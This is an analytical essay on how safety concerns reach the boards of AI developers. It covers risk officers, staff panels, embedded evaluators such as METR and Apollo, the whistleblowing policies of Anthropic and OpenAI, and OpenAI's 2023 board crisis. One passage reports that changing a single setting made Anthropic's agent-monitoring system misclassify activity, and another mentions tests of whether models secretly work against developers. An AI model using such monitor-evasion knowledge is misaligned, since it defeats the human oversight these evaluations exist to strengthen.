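Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a bank's risk officer is its Responsible Scaling Officer. Directors cannot tell from a Risk Report approved by both the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the officer wanted to wait another month. The two outside directors on the safety and risk committee could find out by asking the officer without Amodei present. At OpenAI, the SSC could likewise question the people who run the safety tests without the company's leaders present, after those leaders have given their briefing.

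These sessions work much better as a fixed agenda item, because having to request one signals a dispute with the chief executive. Directors can also ask the same routine questions each time, such as whether anyone asked the officer to change the report, or which test the officer would have liked to repeat. If an officer who has answered "none" at several sessions then hesitates, the directors learn that something may have changed.

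The officer may still be careful about what she says, because she has to keep working with the chief executive. The board's say over her dismissal gives her some protection, but the chief executive can still leave her out of important meetings. She may also have her own reason to shade the truth if her team designed the safeguards, since she would then be partly responsible for their failure.

### Meetings with staff below senior management

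Directors can check what senior officers tell them by talking to the people who do the work. Guidance from the Financial Reporting Council, the regulator responsible for the UK Corporate Governance Code, suggests site visits, discussion groups and meetings with rising staff without senior management present.

Netflix went much further by having its directors observe monthly and quarterly management meetings, as David Larcker and Brian Tayan of Stanford described in *Netflix Approach to Governance* (2018). Before board meetings, directors read a memo of about 30 pages with links to the underlying analysis, and they could open the company's internal files and question the people who had written them. Reed Hastings, who helped design this system, now sits on Anthropic's board. Netflix's secrets were less dangerous than an AI developer's, and its chief executive wanted the directors in the meetings.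 A chief executive with something to hide would be unlikely to set up such a system.

What directors learn from meeting staff depends greatly on who chooses the staff. Suppose 3 of a developer's 60 safety testers know that testing on a model stopped early, and a director meets 6 testers. If management chooses the six, the director may well meet none of the three who know. If the director draws the names at random, she has about a 28% chance of meeting at least one of the three, and about a 72% chance over four such visits. The tester also has to mention the problem, which is more likely if the director asks what people would have done with more time than if she asks whether everything is all right.

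### Employees on the board

Some countries give staff a more permanent link to the board. The UK Corporate Governance Code offers boards three ways to hear from their workforce: appoint a director from the workforce, set up a formal advisory panel of workers, or assign an outside director to listen to them. A company that does none of these has to explain what it does instead. Most boards have chosen to use an outside director, and very few have appointed a worker. The code does not cover Google DeepMind, which is based in London, because its parent company is listed in the United States.

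A staff panel could suit an AI developer well. Safety, research and product teams could each elect members, who would meet with the board's safety committee every quarter. Elections would keep management from choosing the members. The panel would also give directors several views of the same launch, which a single outside director with other jobs would struggle to gather.

In large German companies, employees elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the members of the management board that runs the company. They elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000. In the latter, the chair breaks ties, and the stockholders' side can choose the chair. German law forbids employers to penalize employee representatives for their work on the board.

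The best-known study of the effects of giving employees board seats is *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining. Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats. A reform then removed this duty for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared corporations founded shortly before and shortly after the change, because the founding date, rather than the company's preference, decided which rule applied. They checked the results against limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

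The study found that companies with worker directors built up more capital and outsourced less. Economists had worried that worker representatives would use their seats to demand higher pay, and that owners would respond by investing less. The seats did not raise wages, and they had no clear effect on profits or debt. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining suggested that regular communication between workers and owners might explain the extra investment, although they could not observe boardroom discussions.

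This is good evidence against the fear that employees on a board will ruin the company. It doesn't show much about whether dangerous facts reach directors sooner, because the study measured investment and pay, and the reform affected small companies. Volkswagen, a large company, is a discouraging example. Employee representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board in 2015, when US regulators revealed that the company had installed software to cheat emissions tests. Some engineers had known about the software for years, but a representative from the assembly line may know no more about engine software than a director from outside the company, such as a banker.

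If an American AI developer let its employees elect a director, they might choose someone less cautious than some people expect. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic own stock, so a delayed launch could cost them money. They might elect a safety researcher, or a popular product manager who promised to keep the share price up.

### Embedded outsiders

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this an embedded assessment and compare it with on-site inspections of banks, nuclear plants and drug factories. They warn developers that employees may tell the evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. The chance to learn of such concerns is one of the best reasons for a board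 to want embedded assessments.

A small trial at Anthropic in March 2026 showed what such visitors can find. One person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. Neither an outsider without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure nor a director relying on slides would have been likely to notice this.

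Anthropic expanded the arrangement in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment.

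OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower version in November, with four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

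OpenAI's arrangement differs most from Anthropic's in contact with employees. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Under these rules, though, an engineer can't tell Apollo about a skipped review in confidence.

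Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so a skipped review would be outside their scope anyway. He also noted that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, apparently for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees who remember them may tell an assessor very little.

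Transluce has the clearest right to reach directors. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access, redactions and other conditions to the committee, directly if necessary. The committee will therefore have evidence not selected by management, including results about internal models that Transluce may not publish. The terms do not specify whether Transluce can alert the committee to a dangerous finding during the pilot, but the pilot lasts only six weeks.

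OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce has promised to report any refusals, so the SSC will be able to see which requests management denied.

Neither Mother Jones' account of Apollo's terms nor CNA's account of METR's arrangement with Anthropic mentions a similar right to brief directors. Directors can read what these organizations publish, but by the time it appears the model may have been in use for months, and the company may have removed the details that would help a board most. The SSC or Anthropic's board could invite the assessors to speak in private at any time. Apollo's terms restrict the publication of what employees say, so a private briefing could in principle include their comments.

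Charnock and colleagues recommend that, as a standard part of the process, a senior safety employee be accountable for the company's response to each finding, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or to a body such as the SSC or the LTBT. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the reason for such a step, warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who have editorial control and no other significant business with the developer.

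Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Their reports go to the bank's board, and in the United States directors sign the reports to confirm they have read them. METR has no such powers, and a company could decline to renew its access.

Even generous access is of limited use without enough people to analyze the material. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as much worse than human researchers'.

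### Does direct contact undermine the chief executive?

Chief executives have good reasons to dislike some direct contact between directors and staff. For example, a research manager who loses an argument about which project gets more computing power can take it to a director she knows, who will hear only her side. Other managers see that this works and look for directors of their own. The chief executive then has to defend each decision again to directors, and staff become unsure who is in charge.

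Directors can also start managing without meaning to. If a director asks an engineer, "Have you thought about another week of testing?", the engineer may take the question as an order. Directors who understand the technology, such as Christiano, will find it hardest to keep their suggestions to themselves. If one of them helps design a test that proves inadequate, that director will have to judge their own advice. The chief executive may also respond by telling the board less, as the friendly-boards model predicts.

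But chief executives talk to directors in private all the time, and few people call that a faction. Employees who cannot reach the board may leak documents or resign in public, which usually hurts the chief executive more than a private conversation with a director would. Regular contact also helps directors judge complaints. A director who has met 40 testers over two years can tell ordinary grumbling from an unusual warning, while one who has never met a tester may panic at the first complaint or dismiss it.

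The objection applies mostly to informal contact. Neither an audit plan that the board approved in January nor a private session held every quarter gives anyone a chance to lobby. Friendships between directors and ambitious managers are much more dangerous, and they exist even at companies with no formal links.

Many American companies have governance guidelines that let directors contact any employee, but ask them not to disrupt the business and, where appropriate, to copy the chief executive on written messages. Copying the chief executive makes sense when a director wants sales figures, but it would defeat the purpose of direct contact if the director were asking a tester about a skipped review. Few testers would want to rely on the director's judgment of what is "appropriate".

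Under a better rule, the chief executive would know when directors met staff and what subjects they discussed, but not who said what. Two directors could attend each meeting, so that neither becomes an advocate for one group. They would ask about safety rules and test results, stay out of promotions and research budgets, and give no instructions. If they heard an allegation, they would normally ask the chief executive to respond before the board acted, without revealing the source.

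This procedure is too slow for an urgent danger, and too risky if the chief executive is accused of ordering the cover-up. In those cases the directors should go straight to the chair of the responsible committee, who can call a meeting that day and have a lawyer secure the records before anyone asks management about them.

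## How a concern travels from an employee to the board at AI developers

Most engineers never meet a director of their company, and an auditor may not look at their work for months. An engineer who notices something wrong in the meantime has to rely on the company's reporting channel, which management usually designs and runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the rules for their channels, so outsiders can see how a report is supposed to move through each company and who could stop it.

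Suppose an engineer has just helped launch a new model. The company requires a safety review before every launch, but she can't find one for this model. Her manager tells her that a senior executive said it didn't need one. The model may be so similar to the last one that the old review covers it. But she doesn't know whether the executive asked the safety team, and she thinks somebody else should check.

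### Reporting the missing review at Anthropic

Anthropic's published procedure covers only possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps people inside AI companies raise concerns, reviewed the procedure when Anthropic first released it in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that other kinds of misconduct fell under non-public policies.

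The engineer therefore has to work out whether the missing review broke the RSP. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose main risks it has already analyzed in public. Releasing such a model without an analysis would be a clear breach, but a smaller release doesn't need its own analysis.

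If an earlier Risk Report described the review as one of Anthropic's safeguards, the company must either keep doing the reviews or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months. An executive could reply that the missing review was a deviation, that the next report would mention it, and that nobody had broken the policy.

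The engineer can ask whether something is a violation before she accuses anyone. Anthropic (2026) gave staff a new version of the procedure in February 2026 and published it in March. It added a way to ask informally about possible violations, which suits someone who knows what happened but not whether it broke the rules. However, asking may alert management to what she has noticed.

If she decides to report, the February version lets her send an email or use an anonymous hotline. As an Anthropic employee described it in 2024, an outside company ran the hotline, and staff could reach it from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. A random password let them log in again to answer questions without giving their names. The employee acknowledged that software can't protect a reporter's anonymity when only one person knows the facts reported. If four people knew about the missing review,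 management could probably guess who had reported it.

Under the RSP, staff must have a choice of people to take a concern to, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. This improves on the May 2025 version, which mentioned only the RSO. But every recipient can still be a member of management, and the chief executive would qualify as the executive who does not report to the RSO.

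Anthropic's compliance team sorts the reports first. If it decides that the missing review falls outside the RSP, it can send the report to another procedure, and the RSP's rules about telling the board no longer apply. The team could make this decision in good faith.

Otherwise, the RSO or another senior leader investigates. The RSO also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, so he might be investigating a launch he approved himself. If another executive went around him, though, he would have a strong reason to find out what happened. In December 2025 the RSO was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, so an employee with a complaint about Dario Amodei, another co-founder, would by default have reported it to Kaplan.

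If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, though not necessarily an independent one. Under the December 2025 version, such reports went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who also sits on the board. In the 2024 account, she was the board's contact for staff who did not trust the RSO. Others in that discussion objected that an employee might not want to complain to her about her brother. The Anthropic employee agreed this could be uncomfortable and offered to suggest adding another director as an option.

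The RSP's rule about board members has a larger gap because it covers reports about the RSO but not reports about the chief executive. If Dario Amodei were the executive who waived the review, the RSP would not require any director to receive the engineer's report.

### When Anthropic's directors find out

Anthropic must update its board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". The rule is valuable because management cannot keep a report from the directors just by deciding it was wrong. If an investigator finds nothing behind a complaint about a missing review, for example, a director can still see the complaint and ask for the file.

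The delay is a bigger problem, because a report that arrives at a random time will wait about six and a half weeks on average for the next quarterly update, and could wait up to 13. The board gets prompt notice only if Anthropic determines that the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

Together, those conditions can keep the board from hearing early about a skipped review. The investigator may easily confirm that nobody did the review. But the review was supposed to find out how dangerous the model was, so without it there may be no evidence of a material risk, and management could honestly conclude that it had no reason to alert the board early. A better rule would treat a missing required review as material until somebody has done it.

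The RSP requires Anthropic to document each report and its findings, but the directors receive "updates", which could be a few lines written by the compliance team. California's SB 53 is stricter about reports from certain safety staff, which the company must share with its directors every quarter.

Another part of the RSP may give the engineer a more direct route. Anthropic asks for internal comments on the draft of each Risk Report, and must send them to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the approved report. No one has to substantiate a comment first. If the draft describes safety reviews as a safeguard, the engineer can write that the latest launch had no safety review, and her comment should reach every director and trustee.

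This route is meant to improve a document, and using it to accuse an executive would be awkward. The RSP doesn't specify who can comment or whether the board sees the comments in full. The directors also receive the comments only when a Risk Report is due, and after management has made its decision. Still, an engineer who can comment on a draft may reach the board in her own words without having to persuade an investigator.

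At least 200 employees see the final Risk Report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance see a version with as few redactions as possible. An executive who wanted to state falsely in the report that the review took place would have to worry that one of those readers knew it hadn't. But if the report leaves out the review entirely, the readers have no false statement to correct.

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review should not depend on an employee being willing to speak up, but a model might be on sale for most of a year before the review starts.

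If all of these routes fail, the engineer may want to speak publicly. Under the RSP, Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. If an agreement includes such a clause, the employee must remain free to disclose that the clause exists. The engineer could criticize Anthropic for launching without a review, but publishing the internal messages that prove it would be much riskier, because these limits do not cover confidentiality agreements.

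### Misconduct or a safety concern at OpenAI

At OpenAI, what happens to the engineer's report depends heavily on how the company classifies it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, sets out one process for misconduct and a looser one for what it calls AI safety concerns. Her report could fall under either, because OpenAI's examples of misconduct include intentional violations of its AI safety policies, while its examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in the launch process.

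The word "intentional" gives an executive an easy defense. If he believed that the launch didn't need a review, he broke the rule by mistake, and the report is treated as a safety concern instead of misconduct. But breaking the law counts as misconduct even without intent. If OpenAI's published safety framework requires the review, skipping it violates SB 53, and the engineer would be wise to say so in the first sentence of her report.

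OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and checks the people handling it for conflicts of interest. An investigator collects documents and interviews those involved. The employee who made the report should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. If she later reports retaliation, OpenAI may contact her again 30 to 45 days after closing the retaliation case to ask how she is being treated.

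Management still has a large say in how a case is resolved. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as human resources, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. That manager might be Sam Altman if the engineer accused a vice president. If she accused Altman, the investigator should report to the board instead, but the policy doesn't specify this. OpenAI may notify the board's audit committee "depending on the seriousness of the allegations", so staff who work for management are the first to judge how serious the allegations are.

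For AI safety concerns, OpenAI prefers that employees start with ordinary conversations, because these questions often need a lot of context. This is reasonable when two researchers disagree about a test result, but it helps much less when the people in the conversation have already accepted an executive's word. OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it involved good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. An engineer who has heard only that an executive said no has no way to know.

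An OpenAI employee can take a concern to the Compliance team at any time, directly or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that OpenAI started in April 2024. Compliance then consults experts on the subject to determine whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, rather than whether the decision was correct.

A careful compliance officer should find this case easy to decide, because people who launched a model without its safety review probably didn't have enough information. A more timid officer could reason that a senior executive with authority over launches considered the question and made a business decision. OpenAI's policy allows Compliance to close the matter on that basis.

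Compliance may also escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff who review safety evidence and advise the company's leaders. Only the SSC is made up of directors, but Compliance decides "as appropriate" whether to involve it. The conflict-of-interest check appears only in the misconduct process, so the policy doesn't clearly prevent Compliance from sending the concern to the executive who caused it.

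OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. Nobody has to interview the executive or secure his messages. Compliance will tell the engineer when it finishes, but the policy sets no deadline, and the 30-day update applies only to misconduct.

### What changed since 2024

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024) would have served the engineer worse than the 2026 policy, because it sent concerns about "launches" that did not allege misconduct to the teams responsible for the subject. Her question about a launch could therefore have gone back to the people who launched it. The 2026 policy at least puts Compliance between her and those teams and names the SSC as a possible destination.

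OpenAI's 2024 policy was stronger in some respects. It had a process for sending certain kinds of misconduct directly to the audit committee, while OpenAI now says it "may" notify the committee. The 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously. The main text of the 2026 version omits this ban and instead assures employees that OpenAI cannot see the metadata that would identify them. This protects against technical tracing, but a manager could still ask colleagues who made the report.

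AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy and found that the new one addressed eight of them at least in part. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived.

AIWI still objects that the policy gives employees no appeal if they disagree with the outcome and no direct route to the board's SSC. It also noticed that the policy doesn't mention the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may be providing them anyway. AIWI could not tell how independent the Compliance team is of the legal department and senior executives.

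AIWI found that OpenAI's policy seems more generous than the law in one way. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel only for certain safety staff, but OpenAI doesn't limit who can use its Integrity Line. An engineer who maintains servers or a contractor can report the missing review, although OpenAI asks contractors to tell their own employer first if a concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency.

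| Stage | Anthropic: possible RSP breach | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The RSO, another executive or the hotline; a board member if it concerns the RSO | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers first; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| Where management can filter it | Compliance can decide that it falls outside the RSP | Staff can decide that it is not misconduct | Compliance can treat it as a business decision |
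| Where management can delay it | The investigation must be prompt but has no fixed deadline | The employee gets an update in 30 days; the board has no deadline | No deadline at any stage |
| Who can close it | The RSO or another senior leader | The investigator, after agreeing the outcome with a manager | Compliance, with subject experts |
| When directors hear | Quarterly; promptly if substantiated and a material safety risk | If staff consider it serious enough | If Compliance escalates it to the SSC |
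| What directors see | An update; the original is not guaranteed | Not specified | Not specified |

Anthropic's procedure does more to ensure that the board eventually hears something about employees' concerns. OpenAI's covers far more kinds of wrongdoing and gives employees a clearer timetable for the handling of misconduct reports. But a safety concern at OpenAI could go through every step correctly without any director learning of it, unless SB 53 required the company to share it.

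### Writing to a director instead

The engineer could ignore these procedures and write to Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. OpenAI's policy lets employees report misconduct in whatever manner is most comfortable and lists recipients only as examples, so a director might be an acceptable recipient. For AI safety concerns, the policy mentions only normal business channels, Compliance and the Integrity Line.

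The same policy also lists using non-approved communication channels as misconduct. An engineer who messages a director on a private app because she worries that her manager can read her work email might therefore give OpenAI grounds to discipline her, even if the concern she raises is correct.

OpenAI's firing of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026 has made this risk more vivid. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

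*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable by humans, and that he discussed this work with board members and top executives. He understood that senior people supported it. The letter also mentions a rumor about the sharing of a "board-level memo", which OpenAI had never raised with the three.

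There is no public evidence that OpenAI fired Balesni for talking to directors. The company's stated reason concerns outsiders, and a company with valuable secrets has to be able to enforce its rules. But the researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the same warning. An engineer who reads about the case can't easily tell which conversations are safe, so if she is considering a message to Kolter, she may well decide to wait.

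The three addressed their letter to the SSC, among others, after they had lost their jobs. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A similar rule for contact with directors would take OpenAI very little effort. For example, it could state that any employee may write to an SSC member about safety, that doing so never breaches confidentiality, and which address to use.

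### What the other developers have published

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign, supported by more than 35 signatories, to get AI companies to publish their reporting policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* asked for complete documents showing whom a policy protects, what it covers, how investigations work and which outside authorities employees can approach. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* noted that no major AI company published data on how well its reporting system worked.

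One company, which The Information did not name, objected to the attention and sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. The Information also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. A reporting policy reveals very little about how a model works, so protecting trade secrets doesn't explain why a company would keep its policy private.

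By December 2025, two of the six companies AIWI tracked, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a policy. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published nothing or only fragments. At the end of January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published a policy. These counts are almost a year old, and any of the others may have published one since.

xAI does have a policy, or at least told the Future of Life Institute so. This nonprofit, which grades AI companies on safety, surveyed several of them for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and xAI answered that its policy was not public. The accounting channel that the law requires of its parent, SpaceX, need not accept a complaint about a missing safety review.

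AIWI's count did not include Microsoft. Like most large listed companies, Microsoft publishes a general code of conduct with a hotline. Such codes mainly cover problems like bribery, harassment and fraud. An engineer could use the hotline to report the missing review, but she would not learn from a general code who would judge her report or whether a director would read it.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether these companies do better or worse than OpenAI and Anthropic. An unpublished policy could require every safety report to go straight to an independent director. AIWI thinks companies that publish nothing are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. That seems a fair guess, since a company with an unusually good policy would have good reason to show it to potential hires.

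### What makes a line direct

Each person who must pass on a report lowers the chance that it reaches the board. Suppose a report has to get past the engineer's manager, a compliance officer, an investigator and whoever writes the board's update. If each of them passes on a well-founded report 80% of the time, it reaches the directors only about 41% of the time, even if nobody in the chain is especially dishonest. If a copy also goes straight to a director, who notices its importance 80% of the time, the chance that at least one director learns of the problem rises to about 88%. These figures hold only if each person decides independently. If all four people in the chain answer to an executive who wants to suppress the report, the direct copy matters even more.

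The copy should go to a director who is not an executive. If a rule only requires "a member of the board," a complaint about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could go to his sister Daniela, who is also a director. Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who make up the board's safety and risk committee, would be obvious choices at Anthropic, as would Kolter at OpenAI.

The directors' copy should go out when the engineer files her report, not after management has confirmed it. A company could limit automatic copies to reports that a required safety step did not happen or that a senior executive broke a safety rule. The usual objection is that directors would receive too many complaints, most of them mistaken or trivial, which is a good reason not to send them everything. There should be few reports of these two kinds, and if there are many, the directors ought to know. Compliance can investigate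 at the same time, and will often find within a day that a review reported as missing exists under another name.

Directors also need to read what the engineer wrote. "I can't find the review, and my manager says an executive told him we didn't need one" could easily become "Process question about launch documentation, resolved" in a quarterly summary. The summary might be accurate, if somebody found the missing file, but a director who has only the summary can't tell. The company can remove details that would identify the engineer and put management's answer beside her report.

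If the committee's chair has to confirm that the report arrived, the engineer who sent it will know within days if it didn't, and can try another route. A message that Compliance has finished its review doesn't show her whether any director knows about her concern. She should also be able to ask the committee to look again if she thinks the answer is wrong.

Finally, the directors need the power to order an inquiry that management doesn't run. Otherwise the director who receives the engineer's report will ask the company's lawyers about it, and they will ask the executive. The committee needs its own lawyer, the authority to preserve messages and the right to interview staff in private. SpaceX's audit committee can already hire its own lawyers, but SpaceX has no published procedure for getting a report to the committee that xAI had skipped a safety review.

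## OpenAI from 2022 to 2024: what reached the board and what followed

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because they no longer trusted what he told them. He returned to the job within a week. Most of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in depositions during 2025 and at a three-week trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Their testimony shows in unusual detail how information reached the board and what happened when the board acted on it.

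On paper, the board was very powerful, because it ran the nonprofit that controlled the business and no stockholder could vote its members out. By the autumn of 2023 it had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. OpenAI called directors "independent" if they had no financial interest in the company, so by Toner's account Altman counted as independent too.

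### What the directors learned late

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, without telling the board first. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said later (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. She was at first a co-plaintiff in his lawsuit (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Toner, who has no such ties to Musk, agrees with Zilis about the lack of communication.

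The launch seemed much less important at the time. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that ChatGPT began as a research project. It used GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. According to The Atlantic, some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Management could sincerely have thought the launch was too minor to mention. But no rule entitled the directors to notice of every release, so they heard only about those that management considered important.

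OpenAI also had an internal check on releases, the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with Microsoft. The committee's members were staff, not directors. McCauley testified about three separate incidents involving the committee. News reports have sometimes conflated these incidents.

| Incident | What Altman allegedly did | Main evidence | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | Told directors that the safety board had approved all three | McCauley's deposition | How directors established that this was wrong |
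| Test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Did not tell directors that the test began without the safety board's review | McCauley's deposition; Microsoft's later admission that the test took place | Who decided to go ahead |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Said the legal department had told him that the model did not need the safety board's review | Mira Murati's testimony; screenshots that directors saw | Whether the safety board reviewed the model anyway |

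Microsoft ran the India test in a new version of its Bing search engine before GPT-4's public release. According to a 2024 letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office, Microsoft first denied the test and changed its answer only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters asked questions. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that the outside directors learned of the test from an OpenAI employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting, where hours of presentations had apparently not mentioned it.

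The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is firmer because Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, heard Altman's statement herself. When lawyers asked her whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). But her testimony was about what Altman said, and it does not establish that OpenAI released the model without a review. Sutskever, who passed her evidence to the outside directors, said in his own deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

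At the trial, Musk's lawyers went further. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His answer depended on the lawyers' version of events, but he was right about the principle, because a board has a serious problem if it cannot rely on what the chief executive says about safety reviews.

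The directors learned about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies, by chance. Founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how it worked, and he emailed the board and some executives to find out. Their replies revealed that Altman owned the fund, according to Toner's deposition, which Alex Heath excerpted in his newsletter. OpenAI later said that it had temporarily put the fund in Altman's name because this was the quickest way to start it, and that he had no personal investment in it. Even on that account, three directors responsible for watching for conflicts of interest did not know who owned a fund that carried the company's name.

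### The struggle over board seats

Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more active director after seeing a GPT-4 demonstration in the summer of 2022. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo leave. Altman cited a conflict of interest because Quora had a product that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. According to Toner, however, the board had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training competing advanced models would disqualify a director, and Quora was not training any such models.

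Brockman then gave another reason, that communication inside OpenAI was getting confused because D'Angelo was both a customer and a director. Toner concluded that the two men were looking for an excuse to remove someone who had begun to govern more actively. She could not know their motives, and the worry about customers was reasonable. Critics raised it again in 2026 about two newer OpenAI directors whose companies buy its products. But the reason for removing D'Angelo had changed within one email exchange, which gave the other directors grounds for suspicion.

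The board was also trying to add members. It considered four AI safety experts: Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano. Toner said that Altman mostly proposed people from commercial startups and contributed to the deadlock. Altman also suggested donating several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea after all three outside directors called it inappropriate.

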